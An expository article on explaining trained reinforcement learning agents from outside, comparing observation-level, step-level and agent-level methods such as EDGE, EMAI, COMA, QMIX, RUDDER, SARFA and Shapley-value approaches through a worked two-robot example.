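# Explaining trained agents from the outside: observation-level, step-level and agent-level methods

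## What can be asked of an agent that can only be watched and queried

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to train systems that play Go and StarCraft II, control robots and manage communication networks. Training usually produces a large neural network but no explanation of why it acts as it does. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to provide that explanation.

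A developer can inspect an agent's weights, but a customer or an outside auditor may only be able to watch the agent, and perhaps give it situations and see what it does. They can still ask three useful questions: why the agent took a particular action, which moment in the run decided the result, and, when several agents work as a team, which of them mattered.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

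At each time step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves into a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The state is the whole situation, and the observation is the part the agent receives. In poker, for example, the state includes everyone's cards, but a player sees only their own. When the agent sees the full state, the observation and the state are the same, and many papers use the words interchangeably.

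The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. The policy changes during training but stays fixed afterwards, and the fixed policy is the one to be explained.

An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game. Its trajectory is the record of observations, actions and rewards along the way, and the sum of the rewards is the return. Researchers often give later rewards less weight:

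G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return measured from the first step.

Nearly every paper uses two more quantities. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the expected return is after taking that action than the agent's average from that state. Both V and Q depend on the policy as well as the state, just as the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish algorithms that learn Q and then take the highest-valued action from algorithms that adjust the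 policy directly. Any estimates of V or Q produced by training are inside the system, where an outside observer normally cannot read them.

In a team, each agent has its own observation and policy, but the environment responds to their joint action. In the cooperative tasks considered here, the whole team receives a single reward, so a record of an episode shows the team's reward but not how much each agent contributed to it.

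### Explaining an agent after training, from outside

One way to avoid the problem is to build an agent that people can read from the start. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives the simplest case, an agent that stores its Q-values in a table. If there are few states and actions, a person can look up the row for a state and see why one action is better than another. Decision trees and lists of rules are similarly readable on a larger scale. But Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that readable designs scale badly to complex tasks and to teams of agents, and that their rigidity often reduces performance.

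A compromise is to train the opaque network first and then fit a readable model, often a decision tree, to imitate it. This needs no change to the original agent. But Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the person reads the imitation rather than the original network. The imitation may also go wrong in situations absent from the examples it learned from.

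Other researchers build the explanation into the training algorithm. For example, they might split the reward into named parts, such as speed and safety, so that the agent learns a separate Q-value for each and a person can see which part favoured which action. Credit assignment divides a return among earlier actions or team members to guide learning, and researchers sometimes use it for explanation too. They have to plan for all of these methods before training begins.

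Other methods examine the inside of a trained network. Poupart and colleagues advocate several of them under the name of direct interpretability. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see what changes. Sparse autoencoders break that activity down into features that people can more easily recognise, and circuit discovery looks for the pathways that carry out a particular job. These methods are usually called "post-hoc" because they are applied after training and leave the agent unchanged, but they require access to the network itself.

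Calling a method post-hoc therefore does not settle what access it needs. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) also distinguishes model-specific methods, which depend on a particular type of policy, from model-agnostic methods, which treat the agent as a black box and work from its behaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues state the black-box condition in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*. The questioner can find out which action each agent takes under a given observation, but has neither its parameters nor its value function. In practice the degree of access varies, and some questioners have only a recording.

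### Two robots and three questions

A small example illustrates the three questions. Robots A and B act together for three steps. The team earns 10 if A presses a switch at step 2 and B walks through a door at step 3, and 0 otherwise. A observes a lamp and the colour of a wall. It presses whenever the lamp is on and would wait if the lamp were off. The lamp is always on, and B walks whatever it observes, so the return is always 10. There is no discounting. A random action is a coin flip between pressing and waiting for A, and between walking and waiting for B.

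Watching alone teaches very little here, because in every episode the lamp is on, A presses, B walks and the return is 10. A thousand such episodes would fit the true account of A and a robot that always presses, whether or not the lamp is on, equally well. To tell these apart, the questioner has to change something and see what happens. The table gives the average return after each of several changes.

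| Change | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Different wall colour, at any step | 10 | 0 |
| Lamp off at step 1 only | 10 | 0 |
| Lamp off at step 2 only | 0 | 10 |
| Both robots act at random at step 1 only | 10 | 0 |
| Both robots act at random at step 2 only | 5 | 5 |
| Both robots act at random at step 3 only | 5 | 5 |
| A acts at random throughout | 5 | 5 |
| B acts at random throughout | 5 | 5 |
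| Both act at random throughout | 2.5 | 7.5 |

**Why did the agent take this action?** A pressed because the lamp was on. If the wall is repainted, A still presses, but if the lamp is switched off, A waits. This is an observation-level explanation, because it identifies the part of the observation that influenced the action. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) gives a practical example, in which a self-driving car brakes suddenly and its operators want to know whether an animal was crossing or a sensor had failed. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a black-box agent's action by searching for the connected set of neighbouring states in which the action stays the same, and for the smallest changes that would alter it. For A at step 2, the state with a new wall colour is inside that set, and switching off the lamp is the smallest change that alters the action.

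**Which step decided the result?** Steps 2 and 3 contributed equally, and step 1 had no effect. This is a step-level explanation. The coin flip at step 2 gives A an even chance of failing to press, which halves the average return. The coin flip at step 3 also halves it, by giving B an even chance of failing to walk. The value functions, if available, are consistent with this answer. V is 10 at all three steps, so it doesn't distinguish between them. At step 1, Q is 10 for A whether A presses or waits, but at step 2 it is 10 for pressing and 0 for waiting.

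**Which team member mattered?** Over the whole episode A and B mattered equally, since the team loses 5 if either one alone acts at random. At step 2 only A mattered, and at step 3 only B. These are agent-level explanations, and they can differ depending on whether they cover a whole episode or a single step. The losses also don't sum: if both act at random, the team loses 7.5 rather than 10, because one time in four both choose correctly by chance.

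In general, none of these answers gives the others. The lamp explains A's press at step 1 exactly as it explains the press at step 2, but the press at step 1 is worthless. Finding the lamp's influence on A's action at step 1 therefore tells us nothing about what makes the team succeed. No part of B's observation explains why it walks, because it walks whatever it observes, yet B matters as much as A. Knowing that step 2 was decisive also does not show which robot to look at.

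The difference between influencing an action and influencing a result also arises beyond toy robots. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that navigates by road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length. The sign therefore influenced the turn but not the distance travelled.

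They draw a third distinction from the same journey. The signs also give the remaining distance, which the vehicle ignores. An onlooker could still use that number to predict how long the trip will be. So a piece of information can be useful for predicting the result without having influenced either the agent's action or the result. By their account, earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often left it unclear which of these things they were explaining, and did not explain outcomes at all. (The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.)

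### Where the three levels come from, and other ways to divide the field

The division into levels comes from a 2025 AAAI paper by Chen and colleagues, who sorted earlier work on explaining black-box agents after training into two groups. Observation-level methods look for the features of an observation that most influence a decision, and step-level methods look for the time steps that contributed most or least to the final reward. Neither could show how much a particular agent in a team mattered at a given moment, so they added an agent level and a method for it, EMAI. They define an agent's importance as the change in reward when its actions become random, which is also the measure used for A and B in the table above.

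Measuring how much each agent contributes to a team can help identify problems. An agent that contributes very little may be holding the team back, and one that contributes nearly everything may be a sign that the agents have not learned to cooperate.

Researchers had asked which agents matter before Chen and colleagues did. Poupart and colleagues cite several earlier papers that use Shapley values to measure individual contributions to a team. Chen and colleagues also discuss the Shapley value, but object that it becomes computationally demanding as the number of agents grows. They claim as new only a measure of each agent's importance at every time step, for agents that one can only query, which is narrower than the term "agent-level explanation" might suggest.

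Each of the three levels also fixes both what gets the credit and what the credit is for, although the two can vary independently. Observation-level methods, as Chen and colleagues describe them, give features credit for an action, while step-level and agent-level methods give steps or team members credit for the return. But Beechey and colleagues measure the influence of features on the expected return as well as on the action. In the two-robot example, the lamp influences only an action at step 1, but both an action and the return at step 2. The levels are still a sensible way to organise the methods, because most methods answer one of the three questions as stated, but it is worth checking which quantity a particular method explains.

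There is no agreed way to divide the field, as Saulières notes in a review of more than 250 papers. Saulières proposes sorting them by what they explain (a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action) and how they explain it. Cheng and colleagues use four groups. Their feature-level and state-level methods correspond closely to the observation and step levels. Their model-level methods rely on policies that people can read, and their dataset-level methods look for the training examples that shaped the agent. None of the four groups is for team members. Milani and colleagues considered only techniques for a single agent, so their survey does not cover which members of a team mattered.

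The most common split is between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers a particular decision, such as A's press at step 2. A global one covers the whole policy, for example, that A presses whenever the lamp is on and B always walks. An account of which steps decided one episode fits neither description very well, because it covers more than one decision but less than the whole policy. This may be why surveys disagree about where to put such work. EDGE, published by Guo and colleagues in 2021, learns which time steps contributed to the final reward. Chen and colleagues classify it as step-level. Cheng and colleagues put it among their state-level methods but describe its explanation as global, and Milani and colleagues group it with methods that break down the reward function.

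## Check what access you have, and why training-time credit does not replace it

*EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, uses only a record of the states, actions and rewards in a finished agent's episodes, with no access to the policy network or any value function. Most other methods need more than this, and the word "black-box" in an abstract is a poor guide to how much more. A missing simulator or an undisclosed reward rules out a large share of published methods, so it helps to establish what access is available before choosing one.

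### Degrees of access

The minimum access you can have is a set of recorded episodes. With these, you can fit a model that predicts the return and see which steps the prediction depends on. This works only if the returns vary between episodes, which they don't in the two-robot task. The record must also contain the inputs the method needs. EDGE takes environment states, so a log of what one poker player saw doesn't give it the input it needs.

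With action queries, the questioner can present any observation they choose and see which action the agent takes. This is enough to learn that A responds to the lamp and ignores the wall. Elashkin and Grumberg work at this level, although their search also needs discrete states made up of separate variables that they can change one at a time. Agents with memory are harder to query. For example, the StarCraft II agents trained in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) act based on everything they have observed and done so far. To query such an agent, the questioner has to supply a whole history, and an invented history might be impossible in practice.

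Some agents also give you access to their action probabilities. These show influences too weak to change the most likely action, such as an obstacle that lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.9 to 0.6. If you can only see the agent's actions, you can often estimate the probabilities by repeating a query. For a probability of 0.9, 400 repetitions usually give an estimate within about 0.03. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only policies, without any reward, to measure how much agents affect their teammates' decisions and whether this influence is related to the team's performance.

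None of this shows how much an action affected the return. Measuring that requires a simulator in which the questioner can replace the agent's action with a different one and compare the returns. If both robots act at random at step 2, each episode returns either 0 or 10, and the average over 500 episodes will usually be within about 0.45 of the true mean of 5.

Some simulators also let the questioner reset to a chosen state, try each action from it many times, and estimate Q directly. Without a reset, the questioner has to wait for the state to come up again. If it occurs in one episode out of 1,000, collecting 500 trials would take about 500,000 episodes. In a deterministic environment, replaying the same earlier actions has the same effect as a reset.

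Finally, the developer may share the agent's own estimates of V or Q. A company could share logged values while refusing access to its simulator, so this is not strictly a higher level of access than the others.

| Kind of method | Least access needed | Needs the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a model that predicts the return (EDGE) | Recorded episodes | Yes |
| Search for changes to an observation that alter the action (STACHE) | Action queries | No |
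| Score parts of an observation, or teammates, by how far they shift the policy | Action probabilities | No |
| Replace actions at chosen steps or for chosen agents, by hand or with a mask network (EMAI) | Simulator with action override | Yes |
| Compute Shapley values for team members over a whole episode | Simulator with action override | Yes |
| Compare alternative actions from the same state | Simulator with reset and override | Yes |
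| Rank steps by V or Q | Value estimates | No |

EMAI is a black-box method in that it doesn't use the agents' internals, but it still needs a simulator and the reward. Chen and colleagues assume only that they can query the agents for actions, yet their procedure begins by running the team for 500 episodes to estimate its normal return. It then trains a masking policy for each agent by repeatedly executing altered joint actions in the environment and observing the reward. An auditor who could query a trading agent but had no copy of the market could do neither.

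The reward may be the harder of these to get. An auditor might be able to buy a driving simulator but not see the reward function the manufacturer used in training. They could substitute their own measure, such as collisions per thousand kilometres. The explanation would then be about what affects the collision rate. That may be more useful to know, but it isn't the same as what affects the return the agent learned to maximise.

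### How training divides the credit

Chen and colleagues argue against explaining trained agents with credit assignment, the division of the return among team members and time steps during training. They say it cannot work in black-box settings, and that any explanation it gives is a by-product that tends to be inaccurate.

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, developed from an older idea called difference rewards. A difference reward compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken some default action instead. Working this out usually takes a simulator, and someone has to choose the default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements by training a critic, a network that estimates Q for the whole team's joint action. The advantage of agent a is then

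Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

Here u is the joint action, u⁻ᵃ is the other agents' actions, and τᵃ is the history that agent a has observed. The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, runs over every action u′ that agent a could have taken. It gives the expected value if agent a draws an action from its own policy while the other agents' actions stay the same. A positive advantage means that the agent did better than its own average, so training makes that action more likely. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting the baseline does not bias the learning, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took.

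Value decomposition takes a different route. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that the team's Q is approximately a sum with one term per agent:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h¹, a¹) + … + Qₙ(hⁿ, aⁿ)

VDN represents the team's value as a sum of terms, one per agent, and each term depends only on that agent's own history and action. It was motivated partly by the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent has already learned something useful and a teammate may learn to do nothing because its clumsy exploration lowers the team's reward. VDN learns all the terms together from the team's reward. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own term, and these choices also maximise the sum.

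QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the terms in more complicated ways. They keep the mixing weights non-negative so that raising one agent's term never lowers the total. They note that each agent's term is strictly a "utility", not a value function, because it does not estimate a return by itself. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) studies QMIX without the constraint on the weights, on the hypothesis that training alone can keep each agent's best choice consistent with the team's.

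Shapley-based credits have a clearer meaning. The credit of agent i is the amount that it adds to the team, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other agents, and v(S) is the return when the members of S act normally and a substitute replaces every agent outside S. If the substitute in the two-robot task is a random action, v is 2.5 when neither robot acts normally, 5 when one does and 10 when both do. A adds 2.5 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its credit is the average, 3.75, and B's is the same. The credits add up to 7.5, which is what the team loses when both robots act at random, whereas the separate losses of 5 and 5 add up to 10.

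Exact Shapley credits take a lot of computation because a team of n agents has 2ⁿ possible groups, which is over 134 million for 27 agents. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) and *SHAQ* (2021) therefore learn approximate credits while training the agents, and Chen and colleagues also count *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as an in-training method. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes Shapley credits as a training signal for teams of language models. To estimate v(S), its method would replay an episode up to a removed agent's first turn, substitute a baseline for that agent and let the remaining agents respond afresh. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the formula over time, treating each action in an episode as a participant.

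RUDDER also divides credit among time steps, but it does so by predicting the return. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network to predict an episode's return after every step. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

credit for step t = (prediction after step t) − (prediction after step t − 1)

The first step's credit is the whole first prediction, because there is no earlier prediction to subtract. The credits add up to the last prediction, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the real return. In the Atari game Bowling, with the reward given only at the end of the episode, this moved the credit to the actions that steered the ball. Across 52 Atari games, an agent trained with RUDDER learned faster than the baseline on 32 and more slowly on 20. RUDDER is still used as a comparison method, for example in *Visual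 Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026).

### Reading training credit as an explanation

An outsider normally can't see any of these numbers. Foerster and colleagues use the critic only during learning, and Rashid and colleagues note that one can discard the mixing network afterwards, so even the developer may no longer have it. This lack of access rules out training-time credit for most auditors, but not for a developer who kept the critic.

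The developer's problem is that credit can be good enough for training without correctly showing what mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward between steps leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as each episode keeps the same total, though a good redistribution speeds up learning. In the two-robot task, the original reward is a legitimate training signal, but it is wrong as an explanation because it places all 10 points on step 3 and gives A's press nothing.

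The credits also depend on which episodes the model was trained on. Suppose RUDDER's network learns from episodes at the start of training, when both robots still act at random, and predicts perfectly. In a successful episode it would predict 2.5 after step 1, 5 after A presses and 10 after B walks, so the three steps would get credits of 2.5, 2.5 and 5. If it learned from the finished robots instead, it would predict 10 throughout, and the credits would be 10, 0 and 0. Neither set of credits matches the effect of making the robots' actions random, which lowers the average reward by 0 at step 1 and by 5 at each of the other two steps.

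Real training data are usually a mixture. RUDDER keeps past episodes in a buffer and replays the ones with large prediction errors more often. The version in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* stores up to 2,048 episodes. VDN and QMIX also learn from stored experience. For VDN, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) derive the effect on its utilities in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. Under their assumptions, an agent's utility for an action is the average outcome when it takes that action, across whatever its teammates did in the data, minus a baseline.

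In a simple example, A and B each act once, at the same moment, and the team earns 10 only if A presses and B walks. If B walked in half of the stored episodes, A's utility for pressing would exceed its utility for waiting by 5, and if B walked in 90% of them, the gap would be 9. But the trained B always walks, so pressing is worth 10 more than waiting alongside it. This is less of a problem for COMA because its critic is trained on episodes from the current policy, although that policy keeps changing until training stops.

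COMA has a different problem, which would remain even with a perfect critic. At step 2, A presses with certainty. The value of pressing is 10, and the baseline, which averages over A's own policy, is also 10. The advantage is 0, even though a random action at that step would lower the team's expected return by 5. When the policies are deterministic, the advantage is 0 for every agent at every step, because the only action in the average is the one the agent took. The table shows how the two quantities change as A learns to press, assuming B always walks.

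| Probability that A presses | COMA advantage of pressing | Average loss if A acts at random instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

The advantage measures how much A could still gain by pressing more often, so it falls to zero as A improves. The loss measures how much the team relies on A's having learned to press, so it rises as A improves. The advantage is the right quantity for training, since there is no reason to adjust an agent that already makes the best choice every time.

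This fault comes from using the advantage as an explanation, and the critic can still be useful. If the critic correctly values pressing at 10 and waiting at 0, replacing A's policy in the baseline with a coin flip gives 10 − 5 = 5, the same as the loss from a random action. But an agent near the end of training hardly ever waits, so the critic has little recent data on what waiting leads to. Its estimate for waiting, the action that matters most to the comparison, may therefore be its worst.

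In VDN, a higher utility for robot A than for robot B is not evidence that A matters more. Adding 100 to all of A's utilities and subtracting 100 from all of B's leaves the sum and each robot's best action unchanged, so the team behaves identically and training does not favor either version. Wang and colleagues show this in general. Their solution for each agent contains an arbitrary term, and the only restriction is that these terms sum to zero across the team.

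The added constant cancels when comparing two actions of the same agent. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to write VDN's joint advantage as the sum of the individual advantages, each measured against that agent's best action. So a developer could reasonably compare how much A and B would each lose by switching to another action, subject to the problem of old data. This comparison doesn't work for QMIX, because doubling all of A's utilities and halving the mixing weights that apply to them gives the same total, so the size of the gap between two actions' utilities has no fixed meaning.

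There is some evidence that the credit learned in training can be sensible. Sunehag and colleagues plotted the utilities that VDN had learned in a game called Fetch, in which two agents collect objects for 3 points and return them for 5. The agents received only a team reward, but each one's utility mostly rose before its own pick-ups and returns, and not before its teammate's. But Fetch is a favourable case, because a single agent causes each event that earns points, whereas in the two-robot task neither robot earns anything without the other. The two agents also shared their network weights, which probably leaves less room for an arbitrary shift between their utilities.

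*SHAQ* also argues that one cannot directly explain value factorisation, and offers Shapley credits partly as a remedy. These credits do make agents comparable, since the formula fixes both the scale and the total. But credits learned during training are still approximations fitted while the policies are changing, and an outsider still can't read them.

Chen and colleagues are right that training-time credit is no substitute for a post-training explanation. In their own experiments, value-based and gradient-based scores were less faithful than EMAI's. But their claim is too broad if it means that the underlying methods are useless for explanation, because most of the problems come from the data and the choice of baseline, and both can change after training.

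### Fitting a new model to the finished agent

An alternative is to freeze the policy, collect new episodes and fit a new critic or return model to them, which doesn't require the original critic. The data then contain no episodes from older policies, and the baseline can be a random action instead of the agent's own policy. Guo and colleagues take this approach in EDGE, which fits a new model to predict the returns of episodes collected from the trained agent.

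This makes it a post-training method, so it needs the same access as other post-training methods. A return model needs recorded episodes whose returns vary. To compare pressing with waiting, a new critic needs episodes in which A waits. After training, A never waits with the lamp on, so someone has to override its action in a simulator. They could then average the returns directly, as in the two-robot table, instead of fitting a critic. A fitted critic is mainly useful when there are too many states and actions to test one by one.

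The new model also adds errors of its own. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution can produce spurious rewards, and that their recurrent networks have trouble with very long sequences. They prefer recurrent networks to ordinary feedforward ones because consecutive predictions share the same stored information, so subtracting one from the other tends to cancel their errors. A network that makes a separate prediction from each state can assign credit to a step where nothing changed, just because its prediction error changed.

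Guo and colleagues also note that even if a recurrent network predicts the return well, a standard technique for explaining which steps it relied on can introduce error in two places. The technique approximates the network, and the network approximates the relation between the episode and its return. Attention weights, which some networks compute for each step, may not reflect what the rest of the network does with those steps. EDGE therefore ends in a linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. This removes one source of error, but the linear model can still be a poor fit.

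Value decomposition can also be used after the target agents have been trained. EMAI keeps their policies fixed and trains masking agents, combining the masking agents' values through a critic with non-negative weights, as in QMIX. Credit assignment helps train the masking agents, and the explanation comes from the masking probabilities they learn.

### When the explanation changes the agent

The line between training and explaining is less clear in *MAGIC-MASK*. Maliha and Hougen (2025) criticise credit assignment for needing access to a policy's internals, and say their own method assumes only observable trajectories of states, actions and rewards. Each agent has a mask network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 at every step. If the number is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy; otherwise it takes a random action. The agents also share lists of states so that they don't all explore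 the same ones.

According to the appendix, the method integrates explanation into training rather than applying it afterwards, although that description could also fit a post-training method for teams. The algorithm starts with randomly initialised policies and returns optimised ones along with the masks. In each round, it collects episodes, updates the policies with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), updates the masks and shares the states. The PPO update changes the policy's parameters and uses advantage estimates, so it needs the access that the stated assumption rules out.

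Maliha and Hougen report a final average reward of 22.5 in the game Pong, against 19.8 for an earlier masking method. This may mean that sharing masked states helps agents learn, but it is not evidence of a better explanation, because explaining an existing agent should not change its reward. When each method trains its own agent, differences in the other measures could also come from the agents rather than from the quality of the explanations.

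The paper is also inconsistent about which states count as critical. According to the main text, the mask should randomise actions only where they don't matter, but the algorithm shares the states where it randomised the action and labels them "critical". The appendix instead defines critical states as those with a mask value above the threshold, where the agent kept its own action. Anyone reusing the method would have to decide which definition the reported scores refer to.

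MAGIC-MASK, as published, trains the policies along with the masks. An auditor with someone else's finished agent could not run it, because they could not update the policies, and if they could, they would be explaining a different agent. They could train only the masks, but this would require the reward and a simulator that allows action override, as EMAI does, and Maliha and Hougen's experiments use the version that trains both.

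## Explain one action: which parts of the observation changed it

To explain a single action from outside, we can change part of the observation and see whether the agent still takes the same action. Most methods remove the information in one image region or named feature, query the policy again and measure how much its output changes. Repeating this for every region gives a saliency map, which has a score for each part of the observation and is usually shown as a heat map.

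The difficult choices are what to replace the removed information with and how to score the change. Either choice can alter which region scores highest.

### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents to play Atari games from the screen image and then blurred one small area of the screen at a time. If I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

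I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

M is a mask the size of the frame, with values that are highest at the chosen pixel and fall towards 0 further away. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the frame becomes blurry near the chosen pixel and stays sharp elsewhere. In Pong, blurring the ball makes its position less certain without adding a new object to the screen.

The score for that location is half the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs:

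S = ½ Σ [u(a | I) − u(a | I′)]²

The sum runs over all actions a. The outputs u are logits, the raw numbers that the network turns into action probabilities at its last step. The frames are 80 × 80 pixels, and Greydanus and colleagues computed one score per 5 × 5 pixel patch. Each frame therefore takes 16 × 16 = 256 queries for its altered versions, plus one for the original. Mapping every frame of a 2,000-frame episode takes about half a million queries.

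They used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did. An outsider who can see the probabilities can take their logarithms, which recovers the logits except for the same constant added to each. That constant may differ between queries, so it is best to subtract the average logarithm within each query. If some probabilities are zero, their logarithms are undefined, and the simplest solution is to apply the formula to the probabilities themselves.

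If only actions are visible, repeated queries still work for a stochastic agent, but for a deterministic one they show only whether hiding a given patch changes the action. To get finer scores, the questioner can hide random sets of patches and record how often the action changes when a particular patch is among them. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do something similar for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. These policies output continuous movements, so the score is the squared change in the movement, averaged over many random blur masks. They show that if the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width around the predicted movement, this score is proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

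Memory makes the maps harder to interpret. One of the Atari agents beat the built-in Pong opponent in over 95% of games. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent also carried information forward from earlier ones. A low score for the ball therefore shows only that the current frame added little to what the agent already had. The agent may still have needed to see the ball in earlier frames. Blurring the ball over several consecutive frames would better test whether it did.

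The method can find a real cue. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on frames with "hint pixels" that revealed the right action, and the maps highlighted those pixels.

### The lamp and the wall

In the two-robot task, the lamp is on, so robot A's probabilities for pressing and waiting are (1, 0). Suppose the questioner replaces the lamp with a coin flip, so that it is equally likely to be on or off. Averaged over the coin, the probabilities become (0.5, 0.5), and the score is

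½ [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = 0.25

Replacing the wall colour leaves the probabilities at (1, 0), so it scores 0.

The score depends on how it is computed. Simply switching the lamp off moves the probabilities to (0, 1) and gives a score of 1. Scoring each coin flip separately and averaging the results gives 0.5. All three versions rank the lamp above the wall, but a score of 0.25 from one version can't be compared with a score of 0.5 from another.

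The lamp also scores 0.25 at step 1, where A's press has no effect on the return, because the score measures only influence on the action.

### Scoring the chosen action rather than all of them

The squared difference counts changes to every action, not just the one being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in this tactic, but earlier methods marked it as important because removing it makes every move worse. They also marked a black pawn whose removal made a different bishop move more attractive.

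Their method, SARFA, looks for features that affect the chosen action specifically. It starts from the Q-values of all the actions and turns them into shares with the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The first ingredient is Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share when the feature is removed. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, the shares don't change and Δp is 0. The second ingredient looks only at the other actions. SARFA computes their shares among themselves before and after the removal, and takes the KL divergence D between the two. It then combines the ingredients as follows:

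K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. The table gives an example with three actions, whose Q-values start at 2, 1 and 1. The agent takes the first action. The middle column uses a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues, which scores a feature by the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.

| Effect of removing the feature | Squared difference over all Q-values | Drop in chosen Q-value | SARFA |
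|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action's value falls by 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| All three values fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One other action's value rises by 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA deals with the second case, which is like the white queen, but does much less about the third, which is like the black pawn. In the third case, the other action rises and reduces the chosen action's share. The penalty K is only 0.75, so the feature still gets the highest SARFA score of the three. It's also debatable whether such a feature should score 0. If the pawn makes the alternative unattractive, it is a good explanation of why the agent chose this move over that one, though a poor explanation of what makes the chosen move work.

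Puri and colleagues describe SARFA as a method for black-box agents, but it needs the Q-value of every action. The formula uses the Q-values only to compute each action's share, so someone with only action probabilities can use those instead.

Forty chess players each tried to solve 15 puzzles as a test of the maps. They solved 57% without a map and 72% with a SARFA map, but only 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25% with maps from Iyer's. The paper's text describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than no map, but its own figures contradict this. The puzzle results are good evidence that SARFA's maps point people to the pieces that matter in a tactic, but weaker evidence about what Stockfish's choice depended on, because a map could help people by matching human ideas about chess.

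### Features that work together

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that matter when either one alone is enough to produce the action. Suppose A presses whenever at least one of two lamps is on, and both are on. Hiding one lamp doesn't change the action, so both lamps score 0, even though they are the only reason A presses.

Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of known and unknown features. If an unknown lamp is equally likely to be on or off, A presses with probability 0.75 when neither lamp is known and 1 when at least one is. The first lamp to become known adds 0.25 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each lamp a Shapley value of 0.125. The values always sum to the difference between the action's probability when all features are known and its probability when none are.

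As with teams of agents, computing exact Shapley values soon takes too long. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains two networks to approximate them. The first estimates the probability of an action when only some features are known. It receives states with some features blanked out and is trained to predict the agent's real action probability. Different states look the same once features are missing, so it learns the average over the states that match. The second network learns to predict the Shapley values that fit these averages, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total. To explain actions, FastSVERL needs the agent's action probabilities and a sample of the states the agent visits, but not the agent's weights.

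In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, exact values can be computed, and the approximations had a mean squared error below 0.01. For a probability, that allows a typical error of nearly 0.1. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the two networks took about 1.9 million training updates in total, hardly more than in versions with far fewer states. Beechey and Şimşek could not check these explanations against exact values. The second network's training loss measures only how well it fits the first network's estimates, which may be wrong.

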